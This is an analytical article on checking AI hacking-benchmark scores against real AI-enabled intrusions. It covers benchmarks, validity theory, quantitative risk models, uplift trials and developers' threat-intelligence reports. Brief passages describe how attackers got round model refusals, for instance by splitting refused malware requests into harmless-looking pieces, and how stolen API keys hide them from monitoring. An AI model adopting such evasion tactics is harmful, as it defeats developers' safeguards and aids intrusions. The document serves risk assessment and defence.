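# Checking AI cyber capability scores against recorded AI-enabled intrusions

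## What it means to check a capability score against real attacks

An AI cyber capability evaluation is a controlled test that scores how well an AI model can hack, which includes finding flaws in software, writing code to exploit them, and moving through a network. AI developers and government institutes run these tests, and the scores inform estimates of how much harm people could do with a model's help. Since 2023, developers and security firms have also published accounts of real attackers who used AI. These accounts make it possible, at least in principle, to compare the scores with real events, especially AI-enabled intrusions. An AI-enabled intrusion is a case of unauthorized access to a real system in which an AI model did or assisted part of the work.

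### The tests

The simplest tests are sets of questions, mostly multiple-choice, about protocols, cryptography or malware. A program counts the model's correct answers. One set has more than 10,000 question-answer pairs. *Bridging the First-Hour Gap* (2026), a study of AI in police response to cyber incidents, criticizes these sets for testing knowledge of the field rather than the ability to handle an attack.

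A capture-the-flag task is a self-contained hacking exercise that a model solves by retrieving a hidden string, the "flag". The format comes from competitions between human hackers. Cybench, a widely used collection, has 40 tasks from professional competitions, and NYU CTF Bench has about 200. Difficulty varies widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) mentions an AI system that placed in the top 3% of a high-school-level competition and then solved none of the challenges in a professional one.

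Exploit-writing benchmarks use real software. A vulnerability is a flaw that lets an attacker break a program's security, and an exploit is the input or code that uses the flaw. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026) describes CyberGym, which gives the model a description of a known vulnerability and the program's source code, and asks for a proof of concept, an input that triggers the flaw. ExploitGym starts from the triggering input and asks for a working exploit, in 898 instances. In the comparison in Siddik's *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026), the strongest configuration used Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and produced 157 working exploits, about 17%, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 produced 120. Siddik warns against comparing such a figure with one from another benchmark, because the benchmarks differ in their tasks, success criteria and scaffolding, the software around a model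 that gives it tools, memory and sub-agents.

A cyber range is a simulated network in which the model must break in, find a way from one machine to the next, and reach a goal. Of all the tests, it looks most like a real intrusion. But according to Bengio and colleagues, most evaluations still test isolated skills rather than a full attack from start to finish.

### The record of real attacks

Evidence about real attacks comes mainly from threat-intelligence reports, in which an AI developer or security firm describes attackers it has observed. The useful part of these reports for comparison with test scores is the outcome data: who the targets were, which attacks succeeded, what stage they reached and what harm they did.

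The security industry describes the stages of an attack using ATT&CK, a public catalogue maintained by MITRE, an American non-profit research organization. Strom, Applebaum and colleagues explain in *MITRE ATT&CK* (2018) that the catalogue is based on observations of real attackers. It lists tactics, which are an attacker's goals at each stage, such as stealing passwords, and techniques, which are ways to achieve those goals. In April 2025, the part covering ordinary company networks had 14 tactics and 211 techniques, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2025).

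Researchers can apply the same labels to test items to see whether a test covers the same stages of an attack as a set of intrusions. In *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) labelled 100 questions an attacker might ask a chatbot. Twenty-three concerned evading defences and 17 concerned looking around a machine the attacker already controlled. None concerned initial access (getting in) or lateral movement (spreading from machine to machine), so even a perfect score would give no information about a model's ability at those two stages.

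Comparisons across years need some care because the catalogue changes. In April 2026, MITRE split the tactic "Defense Evasion" into "Stealth" and "Defense Impairment" (MITRE, *Updates*, April 2026), so a count under the old heading has no exact equivalent under the new ones. The October 2026 edition of *Updates* lists new AI-enabled techniques and an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure.

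### From a score to harm

Several steps separate a high capability score from harm such as stolen data or a hospital that cannot open its records. The model must be able to do the task, and attackers must have access to it. They must choose to adopt it over the tools and people they already use, and attempt attacks with it. Some of those attacks must succeed, and the successes must lead to harm. A capability score measures only the first step. Outcome data cover the steps from adoption onward, but only in cases that someone noticed.

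An example with invented numbers shows how loosely capability scores are tied to the number of intrusions. Suppose 500 criminal groups have access to a model, one in ten uses it for intrusions, each of those makes 20 attempts a year, and one attempt in twenty succeeds. The result is 50 × 20 × 0.05 = 50 intrusions a year. Then a better model doubles the success rate, but its developer vets customers more strictly and half as many groups use it. The count is still 25 × 20 × 0.10 = 50, although someone who had only the scores might have expected 100. Someone who had only the count would conclude that nothing had changed.

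Lukošiūtė and Swanda frame the general argument as ordinary risk assessment, which covers what the hazard is, how often it occurs and how bad the consequences are. A benchmark identifies a hazard and provides part of the information needed to estimate its frequency. The frequency also depends on what attackers gain by switching to an AI tool, which can be lower costs, more victims at once, less need for skill or a better chance of evading defences. The consequences depend on who adopts the tool and whether it allows anything new.

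Lukošiūtė and Swanda use the example of phishing, the use of fraudulent messages to obtain passwords or money. The FBI's complaint centre saw no notable increase in phishing in 2023, after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, even though language models write such messages well and cheaply. An industry group that counts phishing attacks saw a slow rise until March 2023 and then a sudden drop, which it attributed to the closure of a service that gave away free domain names. Lukošiūtė and Swanda infer that writing the email was probably never the bottleneck, but they leave open the possibility that attackers were slow to adopt the models. They seem to have been right to do so, because by February 2026 Bengio and colleagues judged it very likely that AI had contributed to the growth of phishing in 2024 and 2025. An early null result may mean that a capability does not lead to more attacks, or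 only that its effect is delayed.

The same two researchers also put their 100 questions to three leading models of 2024. The models complied at least 90% of the time, and the best of them answered a little over half the questions correctly. The researchers still rated the risk as moderate, because an assistant of that quality sped up known methods but did not enable complete novices to carry out attacks. They also address the counterargument that broad testing is a useful early warning because nobody can reliably predict which capabilities attackers will adopt. That is a fair reason to run the tests, but not to treat a score as an estimate of harm.

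### Criterion validity

In psychological testing, criterion validity is the degree to which a test score agrees with, or predicts, an outcome measured independently of the test. This outcome is called the criterion. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) describes three steps for assessing criterion validity: give the test, obtain an independent measure of the criterion for the same subjects, and compute the correlation.

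The two forms of criterion validity differ in when the score and the outcome are measured. A study of concurrent validity measures both at about the same time. For hacking, it would compare the scores of models in use this year with what intruders achieve with them this year. A study of predictive validity would record each model's score at release and compare it with what intruders later achieve with that model. A developer deciding whether to release a model needs the predictive kind, which *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) frames as whether a score predicts performance in real-world deployment. AI researchers don't all use these terms the same way. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) treats predictive validity as separate from criterion validity, but the older definition, which includes it, is the useful one here.

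College entrance exams have been checked in this way with good data. Westrick, Marini and colleagues (2019), in *Validity of the SAT for Predicting First-Year Grades and Retention*, matched the SAT scores of 223,858 American students with their first-year grades at 171 colleges. Students who scored between 800 and 990 out of 1600 averaged 2.50, on a scale where 4.0 is an A. Those who scored 1400 or more averaged 3.51, a full letter grade higher. The correlation between scores and grades was .51, where zero would mean no relation and 1 a perfect one.

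The .51 correlation is an adjusted figure. The raw correlation was .32, and the researchers corrected it upward because they could observe only students who had enrolled, mostly the stronger ones, which makes the relation look weaker than it is. People who study intrusions also see only a selected part of what happened. Even the adjusted figure leaves much unexplained. FairTest's *What is the SAT?*, a page by an advocacy group critical of standardized tests, squares it to get .26, which means the exam accounts for about 26% of the variation in first-year grades. A test can therefore separate groups clearly and still predict individual cases poorly, so a single dramatic intrusion does little to confirm or refute a capability score.

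Checking a score against real attacks does not depend on whether the test looks realistic. Psychologists call that appearance face validity, and it can mislead in both directions. Cronbach and Meehl observe that a column of mercury does not look like a measure of warmth, yet its expansion tracked what people felt and proved more dependable than their sense of touch. Medical exams, by contrast, look like an excellent test for a medical AI system, but in *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*, Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025) see no compelling reason to assume that an exam refined over decades on human candidates measures the same thing in a language model. They propose matching exam questions with real patients' records and checking whether a model that does well on one does well on the other. When they tried this approach on clinical data, they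 found significant gaps in popular benchmarks. Similarly, the realism of a cyber range that copies a company network in every detail is a reason to hope for criterion validity, but establishing it requires comparing scores with real outcomes.

### What a fair check needs

The exam analogy is imperfect in two ways. First, the same student takes the exam and earns the grades, whereas a model takes the hacking test and a person with a motive carries out the attack, using the model and other tools. Second, AI developers may respond to a high score by blocking accounts or restricting the product to vetted organizations, while colleges don't shut out their highest scorers. Few intrusions after a high score may therefore reflect these precautions. Both differences make it even more important to set the terms of the comparison beforehand.

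Checking a capability score against real attacks requires a prediction that the record of intrusions could contradict. One example is "Within a year of release, intruders will use this model to move between machines without human direction, which they did not manage with its predecessor." This specifies a stage of the attack, a time period and a comparison with an earlier model. "This model will help attackers" is too vague to test because it is compatible with almost any later record. Strictly, a prediction should also state how many cases investigators would expect to see if it were true, because a lack of recorded cases may only mean that nobody looked for them.

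The outcome must also be independent of the score. Westrick and colleagues worked for the College Board, which owns the exam, but the grades came from the colleges. Cyber research can easily lose this independence. If an analyst attributes an attack to AI because it was fast and models are known to score well at such work, the score has helped determine the outcome, so agreement between them is not evidence that the score is valid. An outcome can also be poorly measured even when it is independent of the score. Cronbach and Meehl discuss a test of "compulsive rigidity" that researchers might check against psychiatrists' ratings, and note that a rating may rest on evidence as thin as a patient straightening a desk blotter. A careful study therefore reports the psychiatrist's training and how long they saw the patient. Readers of a threat-intelligence report similarly need to know what its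 writers could observe, for how long, and how they knew that a model was involved.

Finally, the score and the intrusion it is checked against must match in model, date and task. A score for one model is weak evidence about an intrusion that used another, and many models are now available, including some that attackers can run on their own machines, where developers cannot monitor them. The date matters even when the model is the same, because better scaffolding can improve its performance after release. Bengio and colleagues cite reports that outsiders elicited more cyber capability than pre-release tests had found. They also report that results from tests in which the model can read a program's source code do not transfer reliably to settings where the attacker cannot see the code. Similarly, a score for a model working unaided is weak evidence about an attacker who mostly uses the model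 to fix scripts.

### The evidence gap

Both the capability scores and the records of real attacks are flawed. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio et al.), which more than 100 experts helped to prepare, lists the assessment of AI cyber capabilities as a major evidence gap. According to the report, scores are too high when the test material was in a model's training data, and too low when testers fail to draw out what the model can do or when it stalls at a step that a human partner would have cleared quickly. The report concludes that performance under controlled conditions gives only limited insight into the potential for real attacks.

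The report also finds that incident records and threat-intelligence reports rarely allow anyone to attribute a trend to AI with confidence. One source it cites found that the volume of data stolen by ten major ransomware families had grown by 92.7%. This is solid outcome data, but the report still judges AI's part in the trend to be limited and probably secondary to other causes. Rising counts may also come from better detection. The report finds strong evidence that criminals and state-sponsored groups use AI in their operations, but considers it uncertain whether AI has made attacks larger or more severe overall. The record therefore provides much better evidence of adoption than of uplift, which is the difference AI makes to an attacker compared with the same attacker working without it.

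Faults in the tests are easier to repair than faults in the intrusion records. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* lists several attempts, including a benchmark that draws on live competitions, so that fewer solutions are in circulation beforehand, and a study that uses logs of a model's actions to separate real exploitation from answers the model had simply found. Researchers can rerun a doubtful test under better conditions, but not an intrusion, and what the victim failed to log is usually gone. Cronbach and Meehl point out that when two imperfect measures disagree, researchers cannot tell from the disagreement alone whether the fault lies in one measure, the other, or the idea that was supposed to connect them.

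## How a test score becomes a prediction about attacks

To predict attacks from a capability score, researchers need numbers that no hacking test measures, such as how many people would use the model and how often they would succeed. So far, researchers have mostly asked experts for these numbers. The prediction's accuracy therefore depends on both the experts' judgment and the score they start from.

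### Where the scores stand

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, tracks hacking ability by the length of the tasks a model can finish on its own, measured as the time a human expert would need. AISI timed experts on just over a third of its tasks and used estimates for the rest, according to its May 2026 publication *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* It then calculates the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time, which was 16 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

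In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Over a year, 16 minutes would grow to about 45 minutes at the slower rate and to more than an hour and a half at the faster one. Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, and AISI could not tell whether they marked the start of a new trend.

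By then the task set was almost too easy. Only six of its tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, within a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task (tokens are the word fragments a model reads and writes). AISI keeps this limit low so that it can compare models over time, and acknowledges that the scores understate what a model could do with a higher limit.

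AISI also tests models on two cyber ranges, giving them up to 100 million tokens. In one, a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, Mythos Preview reached the end in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3. Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete the second range, in 3 of 10 attempts. But both networks are small and undefended, and the model starts with access to them. AISI says its evidence does not show how well the models would perform against defended, real-world systems.

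*Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research organization Epoch AI, combines about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index. Most of the benchmarks measure exploit writing. On this index, the version of Mythos Preview that Anthropic gave to selected partners in April 2026 was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval 3 to 13 months). GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). An earlier internal version of Mythos Preview scored close to GPT-5.5, which explains some of the public disagreement about whether the two models were equally capable.

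Mythos 5, released in June 2026, scored 36.7% on CyScenarioBench, a test of complete attacks. This was a modest improvement on Mythos Preview, which scored 29.2%. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16.6%. Progress in finding unknown vulnerabilities is harder to judge, because the partners' discoveries surged at the same time as spending on the search.

Epoch AI also predicts that if such capabilities became widely available, defenders would have to patch vulnerabilities much faster to prevent a big increase in successful attacks. If no increase followed, access might have stayed restricted, defenders might have patched faster, or the capability might have mattered less than the scores suggested. The prediction gives no number of attacks, and neither does the "seven months ahead of trend" figure.

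### From a score to yearly damage

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, made one of the first systematic attempts to supply the missing numbers. The project came from SaferAI, a non-profit organization that works on AI risk management. It produced nine risk models, each of which calculates the yearly damage from one kind of attack:

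expected yearly damage = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per success

The first step is to define a scenario by its attacker, target and method. The nine scenarios range from email fraud by an amateur with up to $1,000 to spend, to espionage by the top cyber unit of a leading state. One pair of scenarios differs mainly in whether the target is a small or large company, and another in whether it is a small or large electricity supplier. The researchers included these pairs to see whether AI would let attackers take on larger, better-defended victims.

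Next, the researchers divide the attack into steps, keeping only those of the 14 ATT&CK tactics whose failure would make the whole attack fail. In the ransomware scenarios, for example, they leave out persistence (keeping access over a long period) because a fast attacker can do without it. They assume an attack succeeds only if every remaining step does, so its chance of success is the product of the steps' probabilities, each estimated assuming the previous step worked.

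The third step is to set a baseline by estimating every factor in a world where attackers get no significant help from AI. The figures come from police, government agencies, security companies and the trade press, and mostly date from the years before attackers widely adopted AI. A cybersecurity expert reviewed each baseline.

Murray and colleagues then considered more than 20 benchmarks and chose two: Cybench, the capture-the-flag collection, and BountyBench, which uses 40 real vulnerabilities from programmes that pay outsiders to report flaws. They ranked the tasks by difficulty and measured a model's ability by the hardest task it could solve. They then matched one of the two benchmarks to each factor they expected AI to change.

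Some benchmarks fit the factor they are paired with better than others. BountyBench is clearly relevant to initial access because it includes attacks on internet-facing software. For lateral movement, the researchers used Cybench but thought neither benchmark ideal. They also used Cybench for ransom size because its cryptography tasks give some indication of the quality of the encryption, but they noted that ransom size probably has little to do with either benchmark. The experts can therefore infer very little about ransom size from the score.

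The link between score and factor comes from a Delphi study, in which experts make estimates separately, discuss their reasons and then estimate again. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. In effect, the experts estimated what each factor would be if attackers had an AI system that could solve every benchmark task up to a given one. They gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay in between. With ten factors and five tasks, each expert had to make 50 estimates.

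This took so much work that the panel covered only one scenario, ransomware against small and medium-sized companies. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers prompted Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five different cybersecurity specialists, and a human expert checked the answers for implausible values.

In the human panel's scenario, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower, and the humans sometimes predicted an increase in total damage more than ten times as large as the simulated experts did. The results for the other eight scenarios may therefore be too low. The human estimates also had problems. One expert gave a value for AI-assisted attackers that was a third of the baseline, apparently without considering the baseline.

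The last step combines the estimates by Monte Carlo simulation. A computer picks an expert at random, draws a value for each factor from that expert's range, multiplies the values and repeats this many times. The spread of the results shows how uncertain the total is. For the small-company ransomware scenario, with simulated experts and the AI systems of late 2025, the 5th percentile was about $8.8 million a year and the 95th was about $1.75 billion, roughly 200 times as much.

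In seven of the nine scenarios, expected damage was higher with the AI systems of late 2025 than without AI. In the other two, espionage and ransomware against large companies, it was lower. The simulated experts argued that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers, but they also gave narrower ranges than the baseline, which removed some of the highest values and lowered the average. The narrowing comes from the estimation method and is not evidence about attackers. Murray and colleagues call their results illustrative and advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

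### A worked example

In the small-company ransomware scenario, crews of about ten criminals break in through a flaw in internet-facing software, copy the company's data, encrypt its systems and demand money.

Murray and colleagues start from an assumed 700 ransomware affiliates, who carry out attacks with ransomware supplied by someone else. They estimate that 200 of these are crews of the right size and that 80 of those target companies of the right size. Thirty-two of the 80 both steal and encrypt data, and about 10 of those get in by exploiting a software flaw.

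The paper estimates how many attacks a crew attempts each year in three ways. The hours a crew can work suggest 150. Police and industry records suggest three or four successful attacks per criminal per year, which comes to about 350 attempts per crew if one in ten succeeds. The income needed to keep a crew together suggests 400. The paper uses 200, giving most weight to the first estimate.

The chance of success is the product of nine probabilities:

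- initial access, 60%
- execution (running the attacker's code), 50%
- privilege escalation (gaining administrator rights), 70%
- discovery (finding out what is on the network), 85%
- lateral movement, 65%
- collection of data, 90%
- command and control (keeping contact with the victim's machines), 90%
- exfiltration (getting the data out), 85%
- impact (mainly encryption), 80%

The product is 6.4%, although each step has at least a 50% chance of success. Small improvements also compound. If AI raised each of the nine probabilities by one-twentieth of its value, the overall chance of success would rise by 55%, to almost 10%.

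The damage per successful attack is about $0.8 million. Recovery costs $650,000, and the average ransom is $165,000, on the assumption that 30% of victims pay an average of $550,000. The total is:

10 crews × 200 attempts × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year

This implies 128 successful attacks a year. Outcome data can check some parts of the calculation much better than others.

| Factor | Estimate without AI | What outcome data could check |
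|---|---|---|
| Number of crews | 10 (plausible range 1 to 40) | Seized records and lists of victims reveal some active crews, but often not how they break in |
| Attempts per crew per year | 200 (plausible range 75 to 500) | Very little, because failed attempts rarely become public |
| Chance of success | 6.4% | The overall rate requires a count of attempts; investigations can show where some attacks stopped |
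| Damage per success | $0.8 million | Ransom payments and recovery costs, for victims who report them |
| Successful attacks per year | 128 | Known victims, with an allowance for those who stay silent |

Murray and colleagues did a rough check of this kind by scaling up the ransom income in the scenario to cover all affiliates, which gave about $600 million a year. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments, had reported $813 million for 2024. The two figures are reasonably close, but the individual factors could still be wrong because their errors can cancel out.

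Another check agrees less well with the model. At three or four successes per criminal, a crew of ten would carry out 30 to 40 successful attacks a year, but the model's figures give about 13. This discrepancy shows that the baseline could be wrong by a factor of three even before accounting for AI. It does not refute the model, because the historical numbers are rough and it is often unclear whether an "affiliate" in the records is one person or a crew.

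Counts of attempts are even less reliable. One published figure puts ransomware attempts in 2022 at 493 million. According to Murray and colleagues, that would be about 500 attempts a day for each of the roughly 3,000 people in the 700 affiliates in their analysis. They suspect that such counts include each phishing email or network scan as an attack.

Checking the AI part of the prediction requires comparing harm over time. A companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), gives the example of a predicted tenfold rise in damage. If yearly estimates of harm showed no effect, the risk model's developers would know they had to review it. A predicted doubling would be much harder to check. Surveys by the security company Sophos, which the cyber report cites, found that the average ransom payment rose 2.6-fold in one year and fell by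 half in another. Swings of that size could easily hide a doubling caused by AI.

The risk models also assume that attackers have unrestricted access to AI and that defences do not improve in response. If damage were lower than predicted, the experts might have overestimated AI's usefulness, but safeguards or better defences could also be responsible. A fair test would have to measure these factors separately. When SaferAI presented its models, it had not yet compared them with real incident data, a step it described as essential.

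### Should experts estimate the total directly?

Critics of this approach have suggested describing a new AI model to experts and asking how much damage it would cause, instead of asking them dozens of narrow questions. An expert who estimates the total directly can allow for effects that the multiplication leaves out. For example, profitable attacks attract more attackers, heavy losses make companies spend more on security, and the easiest targets run out. The critics add that if experts agree on the narrow questions but disagree about the total, a calculation whose structure the organizers chose will not show that disagreement.

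The SaferAI researchers reply that experts find narrow questions easier and are more likely to interpret them the same way. Two people asked about total damage may be imagining different attackers and victims. The researchers cite older studies in which breaking a question into parts improved estimates, and point out that a single total would not show defenders where the risk comes from. But they concede that their models are static and treat the factors as independent. They are also unsure whether narrow questions still give a better estimate once the answers are multiplied together. They would like to try both methods and use the direct estimates to calibrate the detailed ones.

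The detailed method is clearly better for checking predictions against events because, when a prediction fails, investigators can look for the factor responsible, provided that data on it exist. They can't do this with a direct estimate of $500 million. The critics may still be right about accuracy, since a model can have well-estimated parts and a wrong total if it leaves out something important. Only a record of past predictions and outcomes could show which method works better, and none exists yet.

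### Using misuse records to choose tests

The SaferAI researchers had to use existing benchmarks, some of which fit their purpose poorly. Google DeepMind instead used records of real attacks to decide what to test. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, which Google's Threat Intelligence Group had catalogued. They combined these with Google's data on other security incidents and a public database of major attacks.

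The recorded uses covered every stage of an attack. People asked AI for help with researching known vulnerabilities, writing malicious scripts, making fraudulent emails more persuasive and finding sensitive documents in large collections of data. The researchers derived seven typical kinds of attack from these uses, including phishing, malware and denial-of-service attacks, which overload a website or network. They prioritized kinds that were common, did serious damage and seemed likely to benefit from AI.

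Rodriguez and colleagues then looked for bottlenecks, the stages that took attackers the most time, effort or expertise. They used detailed reconstructions of past intrusions and asked experts to estimate the relative cost of each stage. They reason that making a cheap step cheaper changes little, but if AI does in a day what used to take a specialist months, attacks that were once too expensive may become worthwhile. They compare their method to measuring inflation, in which researchers would track the costs of a "basket" of typical attacks as AI improves.

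The researchers used 50 challenges from an outside company. The challenges were not public, so models were unlikely to have seen the solutions in training. An experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 11 of the 50, including 4 of the 28 medium challenges and 1 of the 12 hard ones. The researchers concluded that AI at the time mainly helped attackers work faster and on a larger scale, without giving them breakthrough abilities. They also found that existing evaluations concentrated on exploiting vulnerabilities and often neglected reconnaissance, evasion of defences and persistence.

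Comparing a test with real attacks is a sensible way to improve its coverage, the range of attackers' activities it includes. The 100 chatbot questions that Lukošiūtė and Swanda labelled included none on initial access or lateral movement, and such a comparison would have exposed that gap before anyone ran the test. But good coverage does not make a score a valid predictor. The 12,000 cases show what people tried to do with AI, but not whether people with access to a higher-scoring model succeed more often.

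Validation would also need attacks recorded after the tests were fixed, to see whether higher-scoring models did more for their users. The existing misuse records influenced the choice of tests, so a match between the two is partly built in. Those older records also reflect what people thought earlier models could do, since few attackers would ask a chatbot to run an entire intrusion if they expected it to fail at the first step.

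### Measuring uplift with people

An experiment can measure uplift more directly. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial that RAND, an American research organization, carried out for AISI. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people worked on hacking challenges, half with access to AI and half without. The study concerned attackers below expert level, and its participants included both novices and people with a technical background. The AI models included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

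The challenges included three complete attack chains. On the easiest, access to AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among technical participants. Hardly anyone completed the harder chains, with or without AI. These differences were generally not statistically significant, so chance could explain them.

AI may still have made a difference. If half the participants were novices, each group would have had about 39 of them. Chance alone could then move the difference in completion rates by around 20 points in either direction, so the trial could easily miss a real effect of 18 points. The harder chains gave even less information, because a moderate benefit won't show up on a task that almost everyone fails with and without AI.

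On individual steps, novices benefited most on the first questions of each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, because AI seemed to give people the basic skills or motivation to keep going. In SaferAI's terms, such an effect would mainly increase the number of attackers and might do little to improve an experienced crew's chance of success. Novices who finished a challenge also did so 2.2 times as fast with AI, compared with 1.4 times for technical participants, though these differences were not statistically significant either.

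Safeguards also affected the results. Half of the participants with AI access had a model refuse a request, and 40% of those participants needed three or more follow-ups. The trial therefore measured AI products with their restrictions in place, while SaferAI's calculation assumes attackers have bypassed them.

An uplift trial comes closer to real attacks than a capability score does, because it includes the person using the AI and has a comparison group without AI. But it is still a test, and the participants faced no risk of arrest and attacked only exercise targets. All the models named in the study also came before Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, so its results may underestimate what newer models can do for a novice. Murray and colleagues also point out that nobody can run a realistic trial with a state's best hackers attacking an espionage target. Forecasters still depend on expert judgement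 for attackers of that kind.

### Developers' thresholds as predictions

AI developers also turn test results into statements about attackers, usually without numbers. Their safety frameworks define levels of dangerous capability and require stronger safeguards once a model reaches them. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) rates a model "High" in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations. A model can do this by automating either complete operations against reasonably well-protected targets or the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice.

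One way to reach the more demanding "Critical" level is to find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has a level for models that help enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale.

Events can refute some judgements under these definitions more easily than others. If a developer rates its model below "High", one well-documented case of attackers using it to automate a complete operation against a well-protected company would show that the rating was wrong. A "High" rating is much harder to refute, because a model may be able to automate such an attack even if no attacker ever uses it that way, and an absence of attacks may only reflect the restrictions that follow the rating. A precautionary "High" rating, given because the developer's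 tests could not rule the capability out, is harder still to refute.

The "bottlenecks" part of the definition has effects that are easier to observe. If a model removes a bottleneck and attackers can use it freely, they should need less time or fewer skilled people for that stage of an attack, or be able to attack more victims with the same resources. Investigators could look for these changes, but to attribute them to the model they would also need to know what similar attackers achieved without it. The first part of OpenAI's "Critical" definition is easier to test in a laboratory, where researchers can give the model well-protected systems and count the working exploits. This is faster and safer than waiting for criminals to demonstrate the same ability.

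Google DeepMind's definition depends on expected harm, which is the average harm across possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. A model could meet it by slightly raising the chance of a very damaging attack, even if most years passed without one. A single year's losses therefore could not refute the claim that a model meets the definition, unless the developer had said in advance how much harm it expected and how likely the worst cases were.

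## What AI developers record about hackers who use their models

When someone uses ChatGPT or Claude through the developer's own service, every request and answer passes through the developer's computers. The developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, can therefore watch attackers prepare an intrusion and sometimes carry it out. Their threat-intelligence reports are the most direct evidence of what hackers ask AI to do, but they contain much less about whether the hacking worked, which a comparison with capability scores needs most.

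### From usage logs to a published case

An investigation can start when an automated classifier flags an account that seems to break the developer's rules. Human investigators then examine the account. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) describes how Anthropic combines automated safeguards with human investigation. OpenAI says in the June 2025 edition of *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* that AI tools also help its investigators, who had exposed ten operations in three months.

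Outsiders also provide leads. OpenAI relied on an assessment from "a credible source" to link the accounts described in its report *SweetSpecter* (2024) to a suspected China-based hacking group of that name. In a later case, someone had registered a ChatGPT account with an email address reportedly also used to send phishing messages.

AI developers often struggle to tell whether an account belongs to an attacker, because many of the requests look harmless individually. The October edition of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) places a good share of threat activity in a "gray zone" of tasks, such as translating text, modifying code or creating a website, that can be part of an honest job or an attack. When OpenAI's models refused one Russian-speaking malware developer's direct requests for malicious code, the developer asked for separate pieces of code, which OpenAI thinks the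 developer then assembled elsewhere. OpenAI's investigators therefore look at patterns of behaviour rather than single requests. In this case, the account holders had also posted about their work in a Telegram channel for Russian-speaking criminals, which gave the investigators outside evidence.

Once the investigators are confident, the developer bans the accounts and often passes technical details to other companies or to the authorities. It then decides which cases to publish. OpenAI divides each hacking case into sections on who the attacker seems to be, how they behaved, what the model produced and what impact followed. For *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic chose the "most notable and novel" activity it had found and warned that the cases "aren't typical misuse".

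### What a developer cannot see

OpenAI could say very little about the impact of the Russian-speaking developer's work, including how many passwords, if any, the code had stolen. Its models had not run any of the developer's tools, and it could not verify anything that happened outside its platform.

Another case from October 2025 shows how hard it is to connect a user to an intrusion. A group of Korean-language ChatGPT accounts overlapped with a campaign against South Korean diplomatic missions that the security company Trellix had described, but OpenAI found no evidence that its models had produced the malware used in that campaign. The same people may have been behind both the accounts and the campaign, but anyone who counted the campaign as an AI-enabled intrusion would still need to show what the model had contributed.

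OpenAI also found no evidence that its models had given these attackers new capabilities. It based this on the models' output, which the attackers could have found in public sources. This finding does not show how much time the models saved the attackers. In a third case, people with Chinese-language accounts used ChatGPT for phishing emails and malware, and OpenAI concluded that they mainly wanted speed and better localization.

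A developer learns more when the model itself does the hacking. An AI agent that runs commands on a victim's machine has to read the results before it can choose its next step, so both the commands and the results pass through the developer's service. This is probably how Anthropic can report, for some cases, how many records an attacker took.

Occasionally the developer knows the outcome of an attack because the developer was the target. SweetSpecter sent phishing emails to OpenAI's staff, and OpenAI's security systems stopped them before they reached company inboxes, SC Media reported. The group also sent such emails to governments, whose inboxes OpenAI could not check.

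Outcomes are easier to measure for covert influence operations, which the same reports cover, because fake posts are public and investigators can count views and replies. Both companies grade these operations on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 (content that stays in one place) to 6. Neither company grades the outcomes of its hacking cases on a comparable scale.

An AI developer also sees only the part of an operation that uses its own models. The Chinese-language group asked ChatGPT how to automate more of its work with DeepSeek, a Chinese model, and OpenAI could not tell whether the group went ahead. An attacker who steals a customer's API key, the code that lets the customer's software use a model, appears in the logs as that customer. One person can also run several accounts, as the Russian-speaking developer did, so the number of accounts in a report can exceed the number of attackers.

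### The two series of reports

OpenAI's series began in February 2024 with a disclosure, made alongside Microsoft, about state-affiliated hackers. Its *Influence and cyber operations* (2024), published that October, included three hacking cases. According to TechTarget, OpenAI had by then disrupted more than 20 operations of all kinds that year. *Cyber threat actors* (2025) followed in February and included a case about accounts potentially linked to North Korean groups.

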